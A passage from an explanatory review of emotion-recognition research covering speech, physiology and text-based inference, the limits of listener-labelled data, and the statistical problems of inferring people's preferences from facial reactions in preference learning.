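Speech conveys emotion partly through prosody, meaning how someone speaks rather than what they say. Older systems measure pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and qualities such as breathiness, and pass the measurements to a classifier. Newer systems use a neural network, already trained on large amounts of speech, to turn the recording into long lists of numbers. Many also transcribe the words and analyse the text.

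Many of the standard collections for training these systems consist of actors reading fixed sentences in an angry or sad voice. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) studied an Italian collection in which 431 speakers acted six emotions and a neutral state, and 829 listeners judged the recordings. A single listener named the intended emotion 66% of the time. The most common answer among five listeners matched it for 79% of clips. A small classifier built on a pretrained speech network identified it about 82% of the time, but it had trained on other clips from the same collection. Answers counted as correct if they matched the emotion the speaker had been told to act. Giordano and colleagues warn that such a label does not record what emotion a listener heard, let alone what the speaker felt.

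Actors also tend to exaggerate. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-year effort to collect more natural speech. They cut podcasts into clips of roughly 3 to 11 seconds, 409 hours in all. At least five listeners labelled each clip with one of eight categories (anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral) or a word of their own, but nobody asked the podcasters how they had felt.

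The listeners agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.41 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two listeners would agree by chance 20% of the time, for instance, a kappa of 0.41 means they actually agreed about 53% of the time. Busso and colleagues consider that kappa high for natural speech sorted into eight categories.

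*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on this material that attracted 93 research teams. The winner of the category task, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models, most of which used both sound and transcribed words. It matched the listeners' label for 43% of the test clips, with an average F1 of 0.43. Random guessing among eight emotions would be right 12.5% of the time.

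Later scores are similar. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen systems in October 2026 on another part of the podcast collection, and the best reached an average F1 of 0.40. The two results come from different clips, so the small drop means little. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) adapted one general audio model separately to each of 35 speech collections. The model's average F1 was 0.66 on the acted collections and 0.40 on the natural ones.

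Low scores on natural speech may reflect disagreement among listeners rather than poor software, since no system can match every listener when they disagree about a clip. But the podcast collection may make the task look easier than it would be in a call centre, because the researchers used emotion-detecting software to find expressive passages, and most ordinary talk is neutral. If few callers were angry, a larger share of the "angry" labels would be false alarms, as with the scowls in the invented interview.

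### When speakers report their own feelings

All seven natural collections in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark use listeners' labels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well models trained on such labels predict speakers' ratings of their own feelings. They knew of only two audio collections in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal. In one, MuSE, people gave 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each and rated their feelings straight afterwards.

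The researchers scored predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient. It works like an ordinary correlation r, but it also falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together:

CCC = 2 r s_x s_y / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

Here m and s are the averages and standard deviations of the predictions (x) and the reports (y). A model trained on podcast listeners' labels predicted how aroused other listeners thought the MuSE speakers were, with a coefficient of 0.48. Its coefficient was 0.03 for the speakers' own ratings of arousal, perhaps because people may sound lively without feeling worked up. Most models did better on valence, with coefficients of about 0.3.

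The human listeners did no better than the models. When their ratings were averaged over each monologue, agreement with the speakers' own ratings was 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. The best models therefore roughly matched the listeners on valence, and training them to imitate listeners more closely would not help much.

Listeners' and speakers' ratings agreed considerably more in the second collection, IEMOCAP, with coefficients of 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But its speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains much of the difference. People who watch a video of themselves see and hear what any observer would, so their ratings may partly describe how they came across.

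Voices may be more informative about changes within one person. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* followed students through a phone app and found that their speech shifted as their mood and stress changed, mostly in ways that comparisons between students did not reveal. This resembles the finding that a tennis player's face tracked her ups and downs fairly well. Arousal alone, however, had no reliable association with the students' speech.

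### Heart rate, sweat and smartwatch stress scores

People can control their faces and voices to some extent, but they have much less control over their pulse. Bodily signals therefore appeal to anyone who suspects that an applicant is hiding something. If anger produced a different bodily pattern from fear and sadness, a sensor could detect it even when the person's face and voice didn't show it.

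*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults. The studies measured activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls automatic functions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, while participants watched films, recalled memories or did other tasks meant to evoke an emotion. Participants' bodies clearly reacted, with 59% of the measures increasing on average across the emotion categories. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses within a single category varied a good deal. The method of evoking the emotion explained little of this variation.

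Barrett was one of the senior authors, and the team interprets the result through the theory of constructed emotion, which says that the body prepares for action. Someone who shouts in anger needs more blood and oxygen than someone who freezes in anger, so sensor readings should differ between the two episodes. Fear could produce the same readings as anger if it required the same effort.

Smartwatches offer a partial test of whether bodily "fingerprints" of emotion appear in real life, where defenders of the idea can argue that feelings may be stronger than those a film clip produces in a laboratory. Garmin's watches calculate a stress score from heart rate variability, the small variations in the time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink when the body is under strain. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress research on college students,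 describes two studies that compared this score with people's own reports. Van der Mee and colleagues found that the score was associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity but not with the tense, highly activated negative moods that most people would call stress. Rosenbach and colleagues found that it only marginally improved predictions of self-reported stress, and that plain heart rate did better.

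These two studies cover one brand and one kind of score, and they did not test whether anger can be distinguished from fear, so they cannot settle whether each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint. They are relevant to an employer considering a dashboard of staff stress. A watch may measure a heartbeat very well, but exercise, coffee, illness and excitement change it as well as stress. The score might still be useful to someone who wants to know when she has been physically keyed up, because she can remember what she was doing at the time.

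### What words add

A recruiter who reads "They moved my interview twice and nobody apologised" learns what happened, whom the applicant blames and what she thinks they owed her. A face shows at most that something is wrong. Many psychologists think judgements about blame and what one is owed are part of what makes an episode anger rather than sadness.

*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (2026), by Koch, Harari and colleagues, provides the best evidence that words reveal felt emotion in daily life. They collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who also rated how content, sad and aroused they felt at the time of each recording. They trained models to predict these ratings and tested them on people whose data was not used in training. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and reported feelings.

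| Information the model used | Contentment | Sadness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, encoded by a language model | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Counts of word categories | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Sound, encoded by a speech model | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness and similar measures | 0.15 | no usable result | 0.11 |
| Best result overall | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Most of the information about emotion came from people's words. The speech model did nearly as well as the text, but Koch and colleagues think this is because its encoding captures some of what people said as well as how they said it. Differences between phones and microphones may have made the measures of pitch and loudness less accurate, so the study probably understates how well emotion can be inferred from prosody in a quiet room.

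The models did not depend entirely on people naming their feelings. When the researchers masked words such as "happy" and "angry", the correlations for encoded text fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Other words were informative too. People who talked about being tired or ill reported lower arousal, and those who said "hope" and "wish" more often were slightly less content, perhaps because they were talking about things they lacked.

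Koch and colleagues got a correlation of 0.35 for arousal, whereas El-Tawil and colleagues had almost no success. The two studies used different measures of success and different kinds of speech. Koch's models also learned from speakers' own ratings instead of listeners' guesses, which may be an important reason for the difference in results. If so, developers who want to know what people feel would gain more from asking a few thousand speakers how they feel than from having listeners label another million clips.

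With a correlation of 0.37, the model would correctly pick the more content of two random people about 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% calculated earlier for faces. The participants had also volunteered, and the researchers had asked them to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings. A job applicant answering questions about spreadsheets would presumably reveal less about their emotions.

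People also leave much of what they feel out of their words. A rejected applicant writes "Thank you for your time" whether she is relieved or furious, because politeness requires it. "Wonderful, a fourth interview" may be sincere or ironic. Silence is even harder to interpret. Koch and colleagues suggest that sadness may appear as subtle cues or silence, which a study of recorded speech would miss. Yet the students in the phone-app study spoke less on days when they felt good, so a system that took silence as a sign of sadness would sometimes mistake a good mood for a sad one.

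Another problem is that most text systems are trained on labels supplied by readers rather than writers. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, is a typical example. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), three people read each comment and chose the emotions they thought it expressed, and two more did the same if no two of the first three agreed. These readers did not know the writers and could not ask them whether a comment was a joke.

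### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can attempt these tasks without special training when a user gives it a recording or transcript and asks which of several listed emotions fits. Zhang and colleagues tested two such audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Without further training, both scored below conventional systems on all 30 collections where a comparison was possible. The wording of the request also affected the results. On one collection of acted English, Qwen2-Audio had an average F1 of 66 out of 100 when asked for the emotion directly, but about 20 when asked to transcribe the words first. The actors had all read the same sentences, so the words gave no clue to the emotion and apparently distracted the model from the voice.

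Bellver-Soler and colleagues found more evidence that audio models rely mainly on the words rather than the sound. Given only transcripts of podcast clips, one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 84% as high as it did with the sound. On 17 datasets in which the words gave no hint of the emotion, the best general-purpose model without extra training had an average F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.42 for the researchers' own small audio-based system. This weakness is a problem for detecting irony, since listeners often need tone of voice to tell that "wonderful" means the opposite.

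These scores measure agreement with listeners or with acting instructions. El-Tawil and colleagues also tested language models against speakers' own reports, using only transcripts. On the MuSE monologues, the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Much smaller models trained on podcasts scored about the same. All the general-purpose models in these three studies are open and fairly small, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable. Those models may well do better, especially at following a complicated story. But with only the transcript, they would still have trouble detecting arousal that speakers did not put into words.

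### Whether models know when people would disagree

Judges often disagree about the same clip. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) found high disagreement for 20% to 34% of podcast clips, depending on the part of the collection. For such a clip, a useful system would give a divided answer, such as 40% sad, 40% tired and 20% neutral, so that the user knows not to rely on it.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that general audio models match the spread of human opinion unusually well, even though they often choose the wrong label. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found nearly the opposite with six models, including the two that Zhang's team had used. They measured log loss, which developers also use to train face classifiers and where lower is better. The best general model without extra training scored 2.10, worse than the 1.86 scored by a fixed answer that ignored the recording and repeated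 how common each emotion was. Even giving each of the eight emotions an equal 12.5% would score slightly better than the model, at log(8), or 2.08.

Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model with five differently worded requests and treated its answers as votes, whereas Bellver-Soler and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly. Chat models tend to be overconfident, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. Five requests will produce a more divided result than the direct probabilities, but some of that division may come from the model's sensitivity to wording rather than ambiguity in the clip.

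Training can fix much of this. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained one of the general models on the listeners' full votes instead of a single winning label, its log loss fell to 1.49. Giordano and colleagues found that training on votes made a system's probabilities match the listeners' votes more closely, although it hardly changed which emotion the system ranked first. So models can learn to predict disagreement among observers, and vendors who sell a single confident label do so mostly by choice.

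### Who decides what an emotion means

In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (June 2026), Keito Inoshita argues that disagreement among judges sets a permanent limit on emotion recognition. Inoshita defines the meaning of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that people from a given population would give it under fixed instructions. Some uncertainty about this distribution comes from having too few judges and shrinks as more are added. The rest remains however many judges are added, because people in the population disagree.

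Small panels also hide part of that division. One measure of diversity is the chance that two random judges would choose different labels:

D = 1 − Σ_c θ_c²

Here θ_c is the share of the population that would choose label c. Diversity calculated the same way from the votes of n judges averages only (1 − 1/n) × D, so with five judges the estimate averages 80% of the true value. A researcher can correct for this across a large collection of clips, but not reliably for a single clip. If a population were split evenly between "confused" and "disappointed", five random judges would still all choose the same label about 6% of the time, which would hide the split.

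Inoshita cites earlier work with colleagues, *LLMs capture emotion labels, not emotion uncertainty*, as evidence that language models reproduce people's most common label well but not how much people's labels vary. To derive a norm from this, Inoshita explicitly adds the premise that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about a quantity the system cannot in principle recover. A kitchen scale marked in grams can't be used to settle a dispute about half a gram. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say, because she knows the most about its context and other people's labels can distort how she sees herself. Inoshita calls this "affective sovereignty".

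For Inoshita, people's authority over their emotions is procedural, meaning that they have the right to interpret their own state and to correct or reject a machine's label. Inoshita accepts that people can misread themselves, and under constructed emotion theory, on which Inoshita draws, no one has an infallible view of a true inner emotion.

This conclusion is appealing, but the statistics support it less than Inoshita suggests, because they measure what observers think. Suppose an anxious applicant smiles throughout her interview and every judge calls her happy. Because the judges all agree, little or nothing about her emotion is beyond measurement on Inoshita's definition, and Inoshita allows a system some limited authority in such cases. Yet she is the person who most needs the right to object. Conversely, judges may be evenly split about someone who knows that she is disappointed. The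 argument from context better supports the person's authority in both cases, since she knows things about her situation that the observers do not.

That argument also depends on how much information the system has. It is strong against a camera that records only a face, and weaker against a system that has processed five years of someone's messages. Even in the second case, a right to contest the label would still be justified, because it can rest on fairness and self-determination instead of on the system's lack of information.

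### A model that knows the situation and the person

The strongest argument for emotion inference is compatible with nearly all the criticisms of face reading. If expressions depend on the situation and the person, as Barrett says, then a system needs information about both, and AI models can increasingly use such information. An AI personal assistant might have data showing that its user slept badly, has a deadline at noon and just received a curt email from her manager. It might also have a record of her sending three clipped replies when she usually writes in full sentences. A close friend who knew all this would make a good guess about her mood and would hardly need to see her face.

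Several findings suggest that context matters when inferring emotion. Observers who knew the scenario behind an actor's photograph relied on it more than on the face. In Koch's study, words, which carry the most context, were the most informative signal. The most encouraging result comes from El-Tawil and colleagues, who had gpt-oss-20B rate from 1 to 5 how personally significant each passage was to its speaker. In the MuSE monologues rated most significant, the model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' own reports at 0.8. Agreement fell to 0.49 at the next level down and was close to zero for the least significant passages.

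A coefficient of 0.8 is far above anything studies of individual faces have found. But the same model judged both the significance and the feeling, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings for obvious errors. In passages it rated 5, people may often say outright how an important event affected them. If so, the result shows that a language model can understand people who explain their feelings. That would be an advance over reading facial expressions, but the accuracy would depend on what people choose to tell.

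Combining signals has helped less than one might expect. The organisers of the 2025 challenge found that combining sound and text worked well for predicting listeners' labels. In Koch's study of felt emotion, however, the best result was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the result from words alone.

Personal history looks more promising, though researchers have tested it less. *Measuring affective state* notes that earlier attempts to predict mood from phones and sensors in daily life had small to moderate success, and suggests that large differences between people may be one reason. It followed 16 doctoral students in the Netherlands for nine months, recording their physiology with rings and logging their phone use, to model each student separately. This is the right kind of design, but 16 people are too few to show how well it would work for others. Research on conversation is also moving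 beyond isolated clips. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026) asked systems to follow a speaker's emotions over several turns and reason about what caused them.

None of these studies gave a leading model the situation, the person's history and the conversation together, and then compared its answers with what the person reported feeling. A fair test would also compare the model with two simple baselines, one that predicts what most people feel in that situation and one that always predicts the person's usual mood. Most people are annoyed when a flight is cancelled, so a model can often be right about an annoyed passenger without having detected anything about her. Cases where someone doesn't have the usual reaction, such as a passenger who is secretly glad to miss a conference, are more informative.

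Self-reports also limit such tests. If people would answer the same question slightly differently a minute later, no model can predict their answers perfectly. Suppose that two such answers correlate at 0.6. Then even a perfect measure of the underlying feeling would correlate with a single answer at only √0.6, or about 0.77, and predictions that correlate at 0.37 with the answer would correlate at about 0.48 with the feeling itself. Some of the apparent weakness of emotion inference therefore comes from noise in the self-reports.

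How well a model can infer emotion depends at least as much on the setting as on the technology. A user who confides in an assistant wants it to understand her and will often correct it when it is wrong. The assistant can also ask "Are you annoyed about the delay, or about how we handled it?", which a system that only reads faces cannot do. A job applicant, however, has good reason to choose her words carefully, and if she learns that employers use models to search applicants' old messages for signs of temper, she will start writing her everyday messages carefully too.

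## What emotional reactions reveal about preferences

Developers use preference learning because people find it hard to specify what they want from an AI system. Developers may ask people to compare two answers. In inverse reinforcement learning, they observe what people do and infer a reward that would explain it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that people also unintentionally reveal information about what they want, such as when they push a robot away or switch it off in a panic.

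People frown and smile all day, which makes facial reactions an attractive source of evidence about their preferences. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, mention people who scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and tell off automatic doors. They expect these reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching, but people produce them without extra effort. Reactions can also show displeasure that choices hide. For example, a student learning algebra from an AI tutor that her school picked clicks "next" after every exercise because the course requires it. Her clicks would look the same whether she liked the teaching or hated it, but her face might show the difference.

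Suppose she frowns at many of the tutor's hints and smiles more often when it shows her a full solution. But she has an exam in June and learns far more from the hints, and she would say so if asked.

### From a frown to a feeling to a preference

To learn from the frown, a system has to infer that the student is frustrated, and then that she wants the tutor to do something else. The evidence for the first inference is weak when the system has only one person's face to go on. But the second can fail even if the first succeeds. If the frown bears on her preference only through the feeling behind it, the two steps combine like this:

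P(wants change | frown) = P(wants change | frustrated) × P(frustrated | frown) + P(wants change | not frustrated) × P(not frustrated | frown)

Suppose 70% of frowns over algebra come from frustration, and 40% of frustrated students and 10% of the others want a different kind of help. A student who frowns then has a 31% chance of wanting different help. If an emotion detector that was never wrong about frustration found that the student was frustrated, the chance would rise to only 40%.

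Cui and colleagues used payment to avoid the second step. Their 17 participants watched a simulated taxi drive badly around a grid, earning points for picking up passengers and losing them for hitting roadblocks or parked cars. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers could be fairly sure what each participant wanted to happen. Reading the faces was still difficult. Six of the researchers watched recordings of the participants beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.21 with the correct order, and only one of the six did clearly better than chance.

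In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people smiled and nodded when a robot did the right thing, and frowned or looked away when it made an error. But some reactions did not fit this pattern, and some people were noticeably more expressive than others. Cui and colleagues add that a smile can mean frustration.

### Liking, wanting and endorsing

Nobody pays the student according to the tutor's score, so what she feels can differ from what she wants. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separated liking from wanting in rats. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve next to a bowl of food. But they still lick their lips much as healthy rats do when someone puts sugar water in their mouths, and researchers take this as a sign of liking. Extra dopamine can make rodents work harder for a sweet reward without any sign that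 they enjoy it more. Even if a system could tell perfectly from these animals' faces what they liked, it would mispredict what they would work for.

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin drew a related distinction in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. For an episode that runs from time 0 to time T, they add up the feeling u at every moment:

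total experienced utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and others, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain, apparently because they remembered it by its milder ending. A good record of their reactions might have shown how much each trial hurt better than their choice did. Anyone who thinks AI systems should make people's lives feel better from moment to moment therefore has a reason to have them learn from reactions as well as choices.

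The student's case is different, because she knows how the hints feel and still wants them so that she can pass in June. People likewise train for marathons and visit dying relatives knowing it will be hard. She frowns because she is stuck, and that frustration still matters. A tutor programmed to treat every frown as productive struggle would keep giving her hints that only confused her.

### How people work back from a face to a wish

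People infer one another's wishes from faces. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested how well people do this when they know what has happened. In one story, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. Participants don't know whether she wants him to live or die, or whether she thinks he was on board. They find out whether John survived, see a photograph of Grace's face as she hears the outcome, and rate each combination of wish and belief.

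Participants worked out what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but what she had believed in only two. Another group, who also saw her face before she knew the outcome, got both right in all eight. Young children also seem to find desires easier to infer than beliefs. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested children of about five. When a character looked equally pleased or displeased before and after an event, the children worked out her desires but not consistently her beliefs.

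Wu and colleagues describe the reasoning with Bayes' theorem. B is Grace's belief, D her desire and O the outcome, while R₀ and R₁ are her reactions before and after she knows the outcome:

P(B, D | O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, O) × P(R₀ | B, D) × P(B, D)

∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible each combination of belief and desire is before anyone sees Grace's face. The model multiplies this by how well the combination would explain her first expression, and then her second. Separate groups of people supplied these plausibility ratings, and the model's answers correlated with participants' at 0.95 or higher. In other experiments, Grace caused the event herself. When her action made little sense given her beliefs and desires, participants could not infer her beliefs even from both expressions.

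To infer what Grace wanted from her smile, an observer has to know what news she received. Smiling at the news that John is alive suggests that she wanted him alive, while smiling at the news that he is dead suggests that she wanted him dead. An observer who saw the smile without knowing the news, and thought both outcomes equally likely, would learn nothing about what she wanted.

The photographs also made the task easier, because the researchers blended standard expressions on the assumption that Grace would look pleased if she got her wish. A real person who wanted a colleague dead would be unlikely to look pleased at the news in front of others. The experiments are good evidence that people share a theory of how wishes produce reactions and can use it to infer wishes from reactions, but they do not test how often the theory is right about real faces.

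### Computing an emotion from goals and expectations

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews a family of such models. Some infer other mental states from emotions, and others predict how someone will react to an event. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents an unusually detailed model of the second kind. It covers a television game, Split or Steal, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

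The model first uses a player's choice to estimate what the player expected the opponent to do and how much the player cares about things such as money, ending up better or worse off than the opponent, and what the audience will think. It then compares the result with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it uses these comparisons to predict how strongly the player feels each of 20 emotions, such as envy, guilt and relief.

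The model's predictions agreed with those of 1,512 human observers, with a concordance coefficient of 0.85. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the researchers stopped the model from inferring a player's motives from the player's choice, and to 0.66 when they left money as the only motive in the model. Social motives affected even predictions of joy. Observers expected a player who stole the whole pot to feel about as much joy as one who split it and took half. So even someone who recognised joy in a player's face could not tell from that alone how much the player valued money. As in the study of Grace, the researchers were modelling observers' theory of emotion, and nobody checked the predictions against what players felt.

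In the student's case, this approach is still clearly better than a rule that a frown means dislike. People tend to get frustrated when they want something, expect to get it and are blocked. Her frown is therefore some evidence that she cares about solving the problem, since a student who didn't care might look bored instead.

Expectations can also make reactions a poor way to compare lessons. Suppose the student expects to solve eight problems and solves six. The next week she expects to solve three and solves five. She will probably look happier after the second lesson, although she did better in the first. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish robots according to how well the robot did relative to their expectations. A tutor that teaches well may raise its student's expectations and get worse reactions as a result.

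### What the situation contributes

In general, a system that learns preferences from reactions needs to estimate:

P(preference | reaction, situation) ∝ P(reaction | preference, situation) × P(preference | situation)

The situation appears in both terms on the right. In the first, it determines what a frown would mean, because a frown at a hint means something different from a frown at a wrong answer or a slow connection. The second term is what people in this situation usually want, which can be estimated without a camera. Suppose 90% of students on an exam course would rather learn the method than just get the answers, and the other 10% are twice as likely to frown at a hint. After one frown, the chance that the student wants to learn the method is still 82%.

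*REACT* (2024), which introduces two datasets of people's reactions to robots over time, reports preliminary evidence that what happened earlier in the interaction also matters.

### Adding up weak smiles

Designers can reply that a single reaction is weak evidence but that a camera collects thousands of them. Suppose the student smiles 35% of the time at the kind of help she prefers and 25% of the time at the other kind, and that the system has these rates right. It watches her reactions to hints, starting from even odds on whether she prefers them. Each smile multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.25, or 1.4, and each moment without a smile multiplies them by 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87. With logarithms, the multiplications become additions. If she does prefer hints, the average gain per observation is:

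0.35 × log(0.35/0.25) + 0.65 × log(0.65/0.75) ≈ 0.0247

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.0247 gives about 119 observations.

This is only an average, and after 119 observations the system would still lean towards the wrong answer about 12% of the time. The observations also have to be independent, but a student in a good mood may smile at everything for an hour. If each lesson provides 20 observations, and any two from the same lesson correlate at 0.2, a standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the number needed by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. That makes about 571 observations, or 29 lessons instead of six. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several signals also requires independence, because it multiplies the signals' probabilities together.

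Twenty-nine lessons is realistic for a product that someone uses every day. The larger danger is that the assumed rates are wrong. Suppose the student thinks it rude to look annoyed, so she smiles at 35% of the help she dislikes, but relaxes and smiles at only 25% of the help she prefers. The system still assumes that she smiles more often at the help she prefers. The table shows the system's confidence after different numbers of observations, calculated from the average log-odds.

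| Observations | Confidence in the right answer if the assumed rates are right | Confidence in the wrong answer if politeness reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 56% |
| 50 | 78% | 76% |
| 119 | 95% | 94% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the assumption is wrong, more data only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. The student preparing for June could produce the same reversed rates without any politeness, because she prefers hints but smiles sincerely at full solutions out of relief. The recordings could be identical whether the system is wrong about her feelings, as with polite smiles, or about her preference, as with sincere ones.

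A third student might rarely smile, doing so at 20% of the help she prefers and 10% of the other kind. Under the assumed rates, the system counts her reactions as evidence that she likes an option only if she smiles at it more than about 30% of the time. After about 62 observations, it would assign a 95% probability to her disliking the help she prefers. Developers could prevent this error by comparing her reactions to hints with her reactions to solutions, instead of comparing both with fixed rates, but this would still give the wrong result for the polite student.

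### When the same behaviour fits opposite preferences

A more careful system could also try to learn whether the student is being polite. But a sincere student who prefers hints and a polite one who prefers solutions both smile at 35% of hints and 25% of solutions, so the system cannot tell them apart however many smiles it observes. If 80% of students are sincere, and half of each group prefers hints and half prefers solutions, the system can never be more than 80% confident about which a student prefers.

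Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because even unlimited data would not identify the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a far more general version. They split a person into a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The pair explains her behaviour π if:

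p(R) = π

Any reward can satisfy this equation, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever reward it is given. The behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they show that this remedy doesn't help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, and in another she wants exactly whatever she does at each moment. For every sensible explanation, there is also another about equally simple one in which she wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, and the polite student is a mild case of this.

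These results hold even if the system has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, so more data would not get round them. However, they depend on measuring simplicity with a "reasonable" programming language, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their result about opposite preferences does not depend on that claim. The theorems are about actions, but they extend to smiles if the planner also controls the face.

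Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's wants or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They think people can judge one another because people share such assumptions. Assuming that most smiles are sincere would let the tutor infer preferences from them, but the tutor would misread the polite student.

### How wrong a model of people can be

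Jeon and colleagues offer a way to write such assumptions down. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, often one that nobody states, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to higher reward:

P(choice | reward) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option)

A larger β means that the person picks the best option more reliably. Jeon and colleagues apply this model to feedback ranging from comparisons to switching off a robot, though not to facial expressions. To apply it to a smile, a developer would have to specify which other expressions the student could have made and what each would have conveyed to the tutor. If her only alternative to smiling is appearing rude, her smile reflects her manners more than her view of the hint. The framework makes such assumptions explicit but does not show that people fit them, and Jeon and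 colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person could do more harm than good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which assuming the wrong set of options was sometimes catastrophic.

No model of a person is exactly right, so developers need to know how much a small error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can differ from the assumed model by as little as one likes and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof constructs this person by changing the behaviour at exactly the recorded points, which real people have no reason to do. If behaviour instead responds smoothly enough to the reward, the expected error has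 a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. It would presumably be small for smiles, which would make the limit loose. The result also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is not true when a system cannot tell sincere students from polite ones.

Skalse and Abate object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this assumption fails in most real cases. They count a learned reward as close to the true one only if the two rank possible courses of action in nearly the same way. By this measure, the standard models are robust to any error in β. But if the system is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, none of these models can guarantee a good result, and the learned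 reward may be almost unrelated to the true one. A tutor might make this error, because the student's preference for hints depends on how she weighs June against the present. The theorem describes the worst case, however, and Skalse and Abate suggest that considering a narrower range of rewards might avoid some of the problem.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) also suggest that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damages inference about a person's preferences far more than the irrationality itself does. Irrational behaviour sometimes even improved the inference when the system modelled it correctly.

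The student may also be unsure at first which kind of help suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she prefers. If the observer can assume only that the learner's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero, it can find her best option by predicting whatever she chose last, but no method can guarantee finding out how strongly she prefers it. The observer can also find this out under a stronger assumption, that she chooses somewhat randomly while her estimates of the options converge on the truth. These proofs concern choices, so the tutor would have to let the student choose between hints and solutions.

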